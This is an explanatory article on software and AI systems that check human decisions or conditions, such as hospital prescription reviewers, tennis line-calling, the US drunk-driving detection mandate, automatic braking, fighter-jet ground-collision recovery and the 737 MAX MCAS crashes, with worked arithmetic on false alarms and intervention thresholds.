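# AI systems that oversee human decisions, and what happens when oversight roles are reversed

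## What it means for an AI system to oversee a person

Oversight means monitoring a decision-maker and having some power to intervene. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), the decision-maker is usually an AI system, and a person watches its output and stops or changes it when it looks wrong. The reverse is also common. Cameras in a car track the driver's eyes for signs of sleep. Hospital software checks a doctor's prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. Trading firms run programs that search their own traders' orders for market abuse. In professional tennis, the Hawk-Eye camera system has been overturning line calls since 2006.

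In a role reversal, the AI checks a person's decisions or condition, instead of the person checking the AI's. The monitored person may be a driver, doctor, trader or line judge. Some of the software is only loosely AI. Many prescription checkers, for example, are lists of rules with no machine learning. The difference matters little to a doctor whose prescription is rejected, since either way she wants to know who wrote the rule and whether she may refuse to follow it.

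Researchers have defined oversight almost entirely as people overseeing AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU body that polices how EU institutions handle personal data, asks in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) for at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce risk, and consider it effective to the extent that harms become less likely and less severe. For oversight to be deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role to somebody and train that person for it.

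Most of this still applies when the overseer is software. The software must monitor the person and have some power, if only the power to interrupt. A dashboard camera that only stores footage does not oversee the driver because it cannot intervene, and a guard rail that can stop a car does not oversee anyone because it does not monitor. The conditions concerning the overseer's mind are harder to apply to software. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that effective oversight depends on access to the relevant information, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. A rule-based checker can have the information and the power, but it makes little sense to ask about its self-control or intentions. Those questions apply instead to the people who wrote the rules and decided when the alarm should sound.

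In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish an overseer from a participant by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could be made, the person is a "gate", usually called a human in the loop. If the process would run anyway and the person could stop or change it, the person is a "switch", or a human on the loop. They count only the switch as an overseer. Hawk-Eye is a clear example of a switch with the roles reversed, because the line judge's call stands unless a player challenges it. Hospital software is harder to classify when every prescription must pass the program before anyone dispenses it. The program is then a gate by this test, since Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it is. But it still oversees the doctor in the ordinary sense, because the doctor has made a complete decision and the program only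 checks it.

### One prescription, step by step

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) call an arrangement "AI-in-the-loop" when a person makes the decisions and could keep making them without the AI. In their example, a doctor treating a diabetic patient for a knee injury prescribes oral steroids for the pain, and the software suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes.

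Two Chinese hospitals use such a check. *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules* (Pan, Lu and Yan, 2026) describes the system at a county hospital in Yuyao and studies antibiotic prescriptions there. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. With details from both papers added, the loop has six steps.

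1. The person decides. The doctor picks the drug and the dose and saves the order. Without the software, the order would now go to the pharmacy.
2. The system observes. In Yuyao, saving an order sends the diagnosis, drug, dose, route, patient details, laboratory results and medication history to the review program, which responds within five seconds. The program can check only what the record contains. If nobody entered the diabetes, no alert about it will come.
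3. The system compares the order with a standard. The Shanghai rules come from national package inserts, clinical guidelines, expert consensus statements and past prescription data. One of the Yuyao rules limits the antibiotic ceftriaxone to one dose a day. In Shanghai an order that complies goes straight on to pricing and dispensing.
4. The system signals or acts. Depending on the rule, the Shanghai doctor sees a reminder that she can ignore, a warning that requires either a new prescription or a written reason, or a block that lasts until she revises the order. Yuyao has a lower level still, which leaves an entry in the pharmacists' log and shows the doctor nothing.
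5. The person responds. Natarajan and colleagues give their doctor two possible replies. She can answer that the patient is in acute pain and that relief comes first, or she can say that the patient never told her about the diabetes, and change the prescription. After a Shanghai warning, her written reason goes to a pharmacist if one is online. The order goes through if the pharmacist approves it or stays silent for thirty seconds. If the pharmacist disapproves, the doctor can still reject that verdict, record why, and issue the prescription.
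6. Someone reviews the system. Yuyao staff revise the rules every month, and the software logs each change. A US government self-assessment guide for hospitals, ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), recommends that hospitals classify and analyse the alerts that clinicians reject, and that they test any AI used for ordering medication once a year.

Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a similar cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The prescription loop contains two such cycles. The software checks the doctor in seconds, while people check the software over weeks or months, so a bad rule can affect many prescriptions before anyone fixes it.

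Several terms describe what happens in steps four and five. An alert signals that the system has found a possible error or unsafe condition, and it leaves the decision to the person. An override is the person's decision to proceed against an alert, as when the doctor writes that pain relief comes first. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients that lets a clinician accept the suggested order, override it with a reason from a list, or defer the matter to the next visit. Deferring falls between complying and overriding, because the clinician holds off on the order without exactly disagreeing with it.

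Other interventions leave less to the person. A block keeps a decision from taking effect until the person changes it. A correction reverses a decision the person has already made. The standard example is Hawk-Eye in tennis, where an official calls the ball in or out, a player challenges the call, and a screen in the stadium shows where the ball landed. If the display contradicts the call, the call is overturned. In a takeover, the system takes physical control, as when a car brakes by itself.

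An AI system can oversee a person without sending its alerts to that person. The software in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* sends its alerts to pharmacists, who sort them and decide which ones to raise with the prescriber. The prescriber may never learn how often the software flags her work.

### Advice, decisions and conditions

Oversight checks a decision that someone has already made, or a condition that is present, whereas advice comes before the decision. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* that most empirical work on people and algorithms concerns advice, where a system makes a recommendation and the person chooses whether to use it. In tennis the order is reversed, and officials make their calls without first seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment.

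The order of advice and decision matters because advice influences the judgement it is meant to help. If a program lists three treatments and the doctor picks one, nobody can say afterwards what she would have prescribed alone. If she prescribes first and the program then flags a problem, the record holds two separate assessments that a third party can compare. They are not fully independent, since people who expect a check may decide differently from the start.

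One product can both advise and oversee. The blood-pressure alert above checks what the clinician has done, and it also advises what to do next by arriving with a suggested order already ticked. It seems best to classify each output by its function. A list of candidate treatments is advice, and an objection to a treatment the doctor has chosen is oversight, even when the same program produces both.

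Checking a person's decision differs from checking their condition. A doctor's decision to prescribe a drug happens at a definite moment and leaves a record. A reviewer can compare it with a written rule, and the doctor can defend it with reasons. Drowsiness is a condition that a driver doesn't choose or submit for approval. The system has to infer it from signs such as drooping eyelids, and someone has to decide how much drooping is too much.

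The available interventions also differ between conditions and decisions. No system can reverse drowsiness, so a car can only alert the driver or take control. The driver can override the alert by driving on, but he can give little reason for doing so, and drowsiness may have impaired the judgment he would use to assess the alert. That may justify firmer intervention for conditions than for decisions. The system's mistakes about conditions are also harder to prove, because a half-minute of drowsiness leaves less evidence than a prescription does.

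### Words for what goes wrong

A false alarm is an alert or intervention when nothing was wrong. The frequency of false alarms depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all checked cases that have the error or condition. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. If a system raises ten alerts and three point to real errors, the value is 30%.

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to valid alerts after receiving many of little value. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's health research agency, attributes it to the number of alerts and the large share that clinicians are right to ignore. Clinicians who get used to dismissing trivial alerts also dismiss serious ones.

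Automation bias is the opposite failing, undue deference to a system. Researchers split it into two errors, a distinction that *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem the system did not flag. The doctor with the steroid prescription might drop a treatment that was right for her patient because of an alert, or she might take the absence of an alert as proof that the dose was safe. The second error is easy to overlook when the AI is the checker, because its silence looks much like approval.

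### Why the reversal is usually partial

In most existing AI systems that oversee people, humans choose the standard, set the threshold at which the system responds, and can switch it off. On the committee that produces the Yuyao rules, pharmacists draft, specialist doctors advise, engineers configure the software, and administrators approve. ONC recommends that hospitals let departments suppress warnings that are useless to them. For example, a geriatrician, who treats only older patients, doesn't need repeated warnings that a drug requires caution in the elderly. In tennis, when Hawk-Eye overturns an "out" call that stopped a rally, the human chair umpire still decides whether to award the point or replay it.

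People can keep some control even when a system takes over from them. When a car brakes automatically in an emergency, it oversees the driver for half a second. Baum and Laux point out that this happens too fast for anyone to supervise as it occurs. But a person who can adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance beforehand, and revise the setting in light of experience, exercises what they call anticipatory control.

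Oversight becomes two-way when people also check the AI's decisions. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes an example from a hospital. Software screens each doctor's order, a pharmacist then separates the true alerts from the false ones, and another pharmacist does a final check at dispensing, which can catch errors the software missed.

People remain in control of AI systems that oversee human decisions, but they are often not the people being overseen. At Yuyao, the software blocks any order that breaks a top-level rule, and the prescribing doctor must change the order and cannot appeal. The hospital controls the software, but at that moment the doctor does not. A reversal of oversight can therefore be nearly complete for the person using the software even when it is only partial for the institution.

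### Four questions to ask of any case

Labels such as "decision support" reveal little about who has power. For any system that checks people, it therefore helps to ask who sets the standard, who can intervene, who can appeal, and who audits.

The standard for judging a person's decisions may come from a regulator, a vendor, an employer, the person's own colleagues, or data. A standard drawn from data deserves some suspicion, because a system that learns from past prescriptions treats past habits as the norm, and people may never have reviewed and approved those habits. Tennis is simpler because the rules define what counts as "in", and the system only has to determine where the ball landed.

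The power to intervene need not belong to the software alone. Hawk-Eye can overturn a call only after a player challenges it, and each player has only two or three challenges per set, not counting successful ones, so some wrong calls stand. In Shanghai, the software can require a doctor to give a reason for going against a warning, and a pharmacist who is online can object to that reason, but the doctor can still issue the prescription after recording why she disagrees.

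When an AI system oversees someone's decision, both that person and the person the decision affects may have a grievance, and their appeals are easy to confuse. In tennis, for example, the player can appeal but the line judge cannot. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) studied how organisations think people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions. Most of the submissions it examined dealt with the people affected by decisions, but some from the health sector asked how clinicians could contest a system's output. A patient whose doctor gave way to a mistaken alert has reason to complain, but may not know there was an alert.

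Organisations can leave the question of audit unanswered more easily than any other. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. They add that one person may fill several of these roles. This is convenient in a small hospital, but it can leave people checking their own work. At Yuyao, the group that approves the rules also resolves disputes about them, and Hawk-Eye is the source of the published figure for its own average error.

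## Setting the alarm when errors are rare

Someone has to decide how strong the evidence of an error must be before an AI system acts on it. A higher threshold spares more people who have done nothing wrong, but it also lets more errors through. When errors are rare, even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound cases that it leaves alone. A doctor looking at an alert cares more about positive predictive value, the share of alerts that flag real errors, which also depends on the base rate of errors.

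Suppose hospital software checks 10,000 prescriptions, of which 100 contain an error. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 90 of the 100. With a specificity of 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound prescriptions, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, or about 15%. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

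If 1,000 of the 10,000 prescriptions contained errors, the same software would be right in 67% of its alerts. A vendor's accuracy figures from a ward where errors are common are therefore a poor guide to how the product will perform in one where they are rare.

### When to intervene

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody chooses how high the score must be to trigger a response. Raising that threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

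Let p be the probability that something is wrong in the case at hand, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Intervening is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should intervene whenever the probability of error exceeds 10%. In cases just above that threshold, about nine out of ten interventions could be mistaken even though the threshold is correct.

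The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that about one in ten cases scored at 10% is wrong. It also assumes that the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed error can be measured on one scale, which is awkward when a sober driver bears the first and a stranger on the road bears the second. A correct intervention must prevent the harm from the error and have no downside of its own. The rule also treats each alarm separately, so it doesn't account for alert fatigue.

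### A drunk-driving detector in every new car

A 2021 US law, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, shows how much accuracy this arithmetic can demand. Section 24220 directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects drunk or impaired drivers. The device may monitor how a person drives, measure blood alcohol, or both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the people in the car. When it detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit" the car's operation.

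NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, says Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. It also cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, the base rate of impaired trips is 0.056%, or about one in 1,800.

A detector with 99.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity in every car would stop about 127 million impaired trips and miss about 127,000. It would also stop one in a thousand sober trips, or about 227 million, so only about 36% of its stops would be correct. The table keeps sensitivity at 99.9% and varies the specificity.

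| Specificity | Wrong stops a year | Share of stops that are right | Wrong stops for someone who makes 1,000 sober trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 5% | ten a year |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 36% | one a year |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 85% | one in 10 years |
| 99.9994% | 1.4 million | 99% | one in about 170 years |

For 99% of stops to be right, then, specificity must be about 99.9994%. To show with 95% confidence that a device is that good, a tester would need about half a million sober trips without a single wrong stop. Overall accuracy is no substitute for specificity here, because a device that never stopped anybody would be right on 99.94% of trips and would score higher than one that was right on 99.9%.

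NHTSA's own estimate is lower. The agency wrote that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both wrong stops and missed drunk drivers, but one thousandth of 227 billion is 227 million. NHTSA does not show how it reached its range, so any explanation of the difference is a guess. It may have been considering the years when only some cars have the device, since equipping one car in twenty would produce about 11 million errors a year. Or it may expect errors to cluster among drivers close to the legal limit, where it considers the current error rate unacceptably high. Someone who has drunk nothing is presumably easier to classify than someone just under the limit, and if so, using a single specificity for all sober trips is too crude.

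The base rate is uncertain too. If impaired trips were twice as common as the estimate, 53% of the stops would be right instead of 36%, but more than 200 million would still be wrong. No existing product is known to reach even 99.9%, and NHTSA told Congress that it knew of no technology whose makers claimed anything close to that.

### The "kill switch" dispute

The 2021 law gave NHTSA three years, until 15 November 2024, to issue a final rule. In January 2024 the agency requested early comments through an advance notice, in which it named false positives as an unsolved problem, along with telling the effects of alcohol apart from drowsiness and distraction. NHTSA then missed the deadline, as two of the mandate's backers in Congress, Dingell and Lujan (2025), complained in their *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*.

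The agency gave its reasons that December in an earlier report to Congress, also called *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. A review of 331 technologies had found no commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment in a person who was driving. By February 2026 the findings had not materially changed, and NHTSA offered no date for a rule. The law allows an extension, and Consumer Reports calculates in *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* that it would run to 15 November 2027. Carmakers don't have to fit anything until a final rule exists, so 2027 models are not required to carry the device, despite the widespread belief that they are.

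Opponents call it a "kill switch". On 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican, to bar spending on the mandate, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Fifty-seven Republicans opposed the amendment. *Vehicle Monitoring System*, from IBTimes UK, quotes their colleague Keith Self complaining that they had ensured "the government can shut off your car whenever it wants".

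Self's complaint misdescribes the law. Section 24220 calls for a device that responds to what it detects inside the car, and its definition of the technology gives officials no remote control. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the campaign group behind much of the support for the mandate, had already said in its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023) that nobody outside the car would be able to operate the device.

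That correction doesn't answer every objection. In an earlier House debate, opponents asked what would happen if the device malfunctioned or left people stranded somewhere more dangerous, according to *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars*, from the Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman. NHTSA shares part of that worry. Activists who want the mandate repealed also fear a cyberattack on a whole fleet, as The Texan reported in *‘Kill Switch’ Drunk Driving Prevention Technology Raises Concerns for Grassroots Activists*. A car is vulnerable to such an attack if an attacker can reach software that can immobilise it, even without a government switch. Consumer Reports supports driver monitoring but, to protect privacy, wants the sensors to work locally and send nothing to manufacturers or data brokers.

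The case for the mandate begins with the 12,429 people killed in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal limit, about 30% of all road deaths. MADD estimates that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year, a figure that Kelley Blue Book repeats in *NHTSA’s New ‘Kill Switch’ Law Approaches Key Deadline*. Preventing that many, about four-fifths of these deaths, would require nearly every car to have a detector that nearly always works, and older cars would take many years to leave the road. The developers of one alcohol sensor estimated its cost at $200 a vehicle, which looks modest compared with the lives it might save. Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, blamed the industry for resisting rules on impairment detection.

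Congress has not settled the matter since. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 37 to 27 against striking the mandate, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*. A month later the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to block implementation while keeping money for driver safety research, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (2026). That amendment is part of a spending bill that lawmakers put off. On 1 September they instead passed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026).

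The long-term highway bill, another possible route to repeal, has also been delayed. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) describes plans to develop one next year. NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule in late October, as Fix (2026), a critic of the mandate, noted in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*.

### A warning light and a stopped car

Much of this dispute is about the two costs in the threshold rule. NHTSA's figures allow a rough estimate of one of them, the cost of missing an impaired driver. The agency values the deaths from alcohol-impaired driving in 2023 at about $165 billion, or about $1,300 for each of 127 million impaired trips, not counting injuries and damage. The cost of a false alarm depends on how the car responds.

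Suppose a detector has 99% sensitivity and specificity, and is right about 5% of the time when it signals. If the signal only turns on a dashboard light, a needless warning might cost a sober driver $1 in annoyance. If one drunk driver in ten heeds the light, each correct warning averts about $130 of harm on average. The light is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 131 signals is correct, a threshold of less than 1%, which the detector meets. If the same signal instead keeps the car from starting, a correct refusal averts about $1,300 of harm. If a wrong refusal costs $200 in taxi fares and lost wages, the threshold rises to 200/1,500, or about 13%, which the detector doesn't meet.

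A 99.9% detector, right in 36% of its stops, would clear that second threshold, and would continue to do so until the average wrong refusal cost about $730. So a device that is wrong in most of its stops could still be worth having, though the alarming totals tend to make this easy to miss. The average also obscures the rare severe cases, since most wrong refusals would cost somebody a taxi fare but a few would keep somebody from reaching a hospital.

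Stopping a moving car is much harder to justify. If a wrong stop in a traffic lane had an expected cost of $5,000, the threshold would be 79%, and even the better detector would not meet it. Even a correct stop is dangerous there, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car. NHTSA accordingly thinks that preventing a car from moving before a trip is likely to be effective, and it is still studying what a car should do once under way. Kelley Blue Book mentions a "limp mode" that restricts speed, which would fall between a warning light and a full stop.

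NHTSA is also studying warning lights for alcohol impairment. Europe already requires driver monitoring that warns of distraction, but a light alone would hardly satisfy a US law that requires the car to prevent or limit driving. The case for a light also weakens if drivers ignore it. With 99% specificity, someone who makes 1,000 sober trips a year would see ten false warnings, and might well stop paying attention. If only one drunk driver in a hundred heeded the light, each correct warning would prevent about $13 of harm. The threshold would then rise to 7%, and the 99% detector would no longer be good enough even for a light.

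An alarm is more likely to be right when the system checks a group in which the condition is more common. Ignition interlocks, for example, make a driver blow into a device before the car will start. NHTSA considers them proven for people with a previous drink-driving conviction, and MADD gives its count of prevented attempts in the title of *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026). If one in a hundred of these drivers' attempts to start the car were drunk, a 99.9% accurate detector would be right in 91% of its refusals.

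A second test could do something similar for everyone else. Suppose the passive sensor's alarm only triggered a request for a breath sample. About 36% of the drivers tested would be impaired. If the breath test were also 99.9% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the sensor's, 99.8% of the final refusals would be right, and wrong refusals would fall from 227 million a year to about 227,000. The mistakes might well be related, since mouthwash could fool both devices. And because a breath sample requires the driver to do something, NHTSA would have to decide whether the combined system still counts as passive.

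## Choosing how far the system may intervene

An AI system that has found a probable error can respond in many ways, from making a note to taking the controls. The response determines how much harm a false alarm does. By the threshold rule, it therefore also determines how probable an error must be before the system should act. The table lists seven responses, roughly from those that leave the most to the person to those that leave the least.

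| Response | What the person can still do | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record the case in a log | Anything, perhaps without knowing about the entry | A reviewer's time, and an undeserved mark against the person |
| Notify the person while work continues | Ignore the message | A glance, and some of the attention that later alerts will need |
| Interrupt until the person dismisses the message | Dismiss it and go on | A few seconds and a lost train of thought |
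| Demand a reason | Go on after writing one | Perhaps a minute, and a justification on file |
| Block the decision | Change it, or find someone who can lift the block | Delay or loss of a correct decision |
| Correct the decision afterwards | Appeal, if the rules allow it | Reversal of a correct decision |
| Take over physically | Cancel or resist, if there is time | An unneeded movement, possibly a dangerous one |

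The order is only rough. Automatic braking takes more control from a driver than a block takes from a doctor, but it lasts only moments, while a mistaken block can delay treatment for days. A correction is useful only if someone can undo the decision's effects. Tennis officials can replay a point after an overturned call, but nobody can take back a drug that a patient has swallowed.

Hospitals use inconsistent terms for these responses. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, a "hard stop" keeps a clinician from continuing unless she does something substantial, such as calling a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that a prescriber must answer before continuing. So when a hospital reports success with hard stops, it may mean either a demand for a reason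 or a block.

### Reminders, warnings and blocks in Shanghai

The Shanghai hospital's prescription checker uses three of these responses: reminders, warnings that require a new prescription or a reason, and blocks. Tang and colleagues counted how many of the 123,914 prescriptions the software flagged in 2024 never went out.

| Level | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
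|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory block | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |

About one in 100 reminders stopped a prescription. Warnings accounted for 91% of all stopped prescriptions, far more than blocks, which the hospital used for fewer than 3% of flags. Blocks stopped less than 100% of the prescriptions they were applied to, possibly because the study counts some revised prescriptions as issued.

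These figures don't isolate the effect of a stronger response, because the hospital matched the strength of the response to the kind of error. Most wrong doses and frequencies triggered a warning, and doctors abandoned 68% of those prescriptions. When the recorded diagnosis didn't justify the drug, the software usually gave only a reminder, and doctors abandoned 1.7%. Tang and colleagues attribute the low figure to the weak response, but the kind of error could also explain it. A doctor who learns that she has typed the wrong dose will probably fix it after either a reminder or a warning, whereas she may have chosen a drug deliberately and would keep it even after a warning. Tang and colleagues recommend blocks for drugs that a patient must not have, warnings for dosing errors, and reminders for low-risk problems. That policy is sensible, but a hospital that follows it can't use its own totals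 to measure how much the strength of a response matters.

A single rule can also considerably change the figures for a level of intervention. One rule, about children's doses of a nasal spray, produced 17,729 flags, and doctors abandoned 15,113 of the flagged prescriptions. If all of these flags were warnings, excluding them would lower the share of prescriptions abandoned at the warning level to 43%.

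A stopped prescription is not necessarily a wrong one. Tang and colleagues had no independent standard for judging the software's accuracy, and some doctors may have given up a sound prescription to avoid writing a reason. When doctors did document a reason, 97% of the prescriptions went through.

Weak interventions may still help in medical prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found positive results in every study of passive alerts, which don't interrupt the clinician. However, none of those studies was a randomized trial, while interruptive alerts did have support from randomized trials.

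### A randomized trial of a near-absolute block

To measure the effect of an intervention's strength, researchers need to randomly vary the response to the same error. Brian Strom and colleagues did this in a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The error was prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely when the two are combined.

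The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to one of two responses. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already standard practice. In the other group, the software refused the order. A clinician could override the refusal by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, called this a "nearly hard stop" because overriding it was deliberately inconvenient.

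The trial counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%), compared with 20 of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered one (13.5%). Reordering was therefore about half as common with the block (42.8% versus 86.5%). Strom and Schinnar's claim that clinicians were 88% less likely to reorder comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.12, and odds ratios exaggerate changes in outcomes this common. The measure is also lenient, since an order repeated after eleven minutes would count as a success. The block worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the groups still differed at the end.

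The hospitals' ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was right to withhold it from the control group. About six months in, the board ended the trial early because four patients in the group with the block had received treatment late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The four patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delayed or missed treatment could have caused.

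The blocks involved only 52 patients, so the four who had a needed treatment delayed or omitted were about one in 13. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the block prevented, and Strom and Schinnar accept that its benefits may not have outweighed its harms.

The on-screen message may have caused part of the trouble. It allowed an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but none for patients who urgently needed warfarin, and it told clinicians ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first. Better wording might have prevented some of the delays, but no list of exceptions written in advance is likely to cover every patient. Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was a pregnant woman's prescription for isotretinoin, which can cause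 birth defects.

### Taking over when only seconds remain

A driver about to hit the car in front has no time to consult anyone, unlike a doctor, who can phone a pharmacist. In *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data, estimates how much automatic emergency braking helps. The study linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states.

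Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 49.1% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes may involve speeds or impaired driving that the systems are not designed to handle. The reduction across crashes of all severities was larger for newer cars, at 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023 compared with 45.5% for 2015 to 2017.

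The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used the number of times another vehicle had hit it from behind as a stand-in. If cars without the system rear-ended another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended themselves, cars with it did so about 51 times for every 100.

False alarms can bias this method. A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to get hit from behind, and the analysis would treat that hit as a sign of more driving. This would make the braking look more effective than it is. The bias is probably small. If needless braking increased such hits by 5%, the true reduction would still be about 47%. But the study gives no estimate of how often cars brake for no reason.

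The 49.1% also includes any effect of collision warnings, because every car in the study with automatic braking had them too. Lane systems allow a rough comparison between warning and intervening. Cars that only warned of lane departure had 2% fewer single-vehicle crashes off the road, which was not statistically significant. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5.3% fewer, which was significant. This is weak evidence that steering adds much to a warning, because the confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap and the data record only which systems the factory fitted, not whether drivers left them on.

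A fighter pilot may be unable to respond to any warning. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. He was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright, climbed, and then handed back control.

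Collision avoidance systems before Auto GCAS mainly gave warnings, which did not prevent enough crashes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that warnings produced false alarms and were useless to an unconscious pilot, while a conscious one could misread them or make the wrong manoeuvre. The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three principles in order of priority: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid a collision, which is the system's purpose.

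To work out when the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. After that point, a pilot would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The nuisance budget is the time between that point and the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground. If the system waits until then, a pilot who is awake and aware of the danger will normally have pulled up already, so waiting reduces false alarms without the need for a better sensor.

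Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.2% under test conditions. In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since late 2014. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

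Pilots generally insist on final authority over their aircraft. The early test team therefore let them cancel an Auto GCAS recovery at any time, but extensive testing changed that attitude, according to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The system in service still has a cancel function, and pilots can also switch the whole system off.

Garmin Autoland, made for private and business aircraft, keeps control until the aircraft is on the ground. It can activate itself if the pilot is incapacitated, or a passenger can press a button. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which ended in a safe landing. One landing is little evidence of reliability, but with more than 2,500 aircraft carrying the system, there would presumably be more activations on record if it often took control without cause.

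### When the system and the crew disagree

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a system that takes physical control is wrong. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

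The pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor it used. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had used them on the same aircraft and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so neither Lion Air crew knew what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

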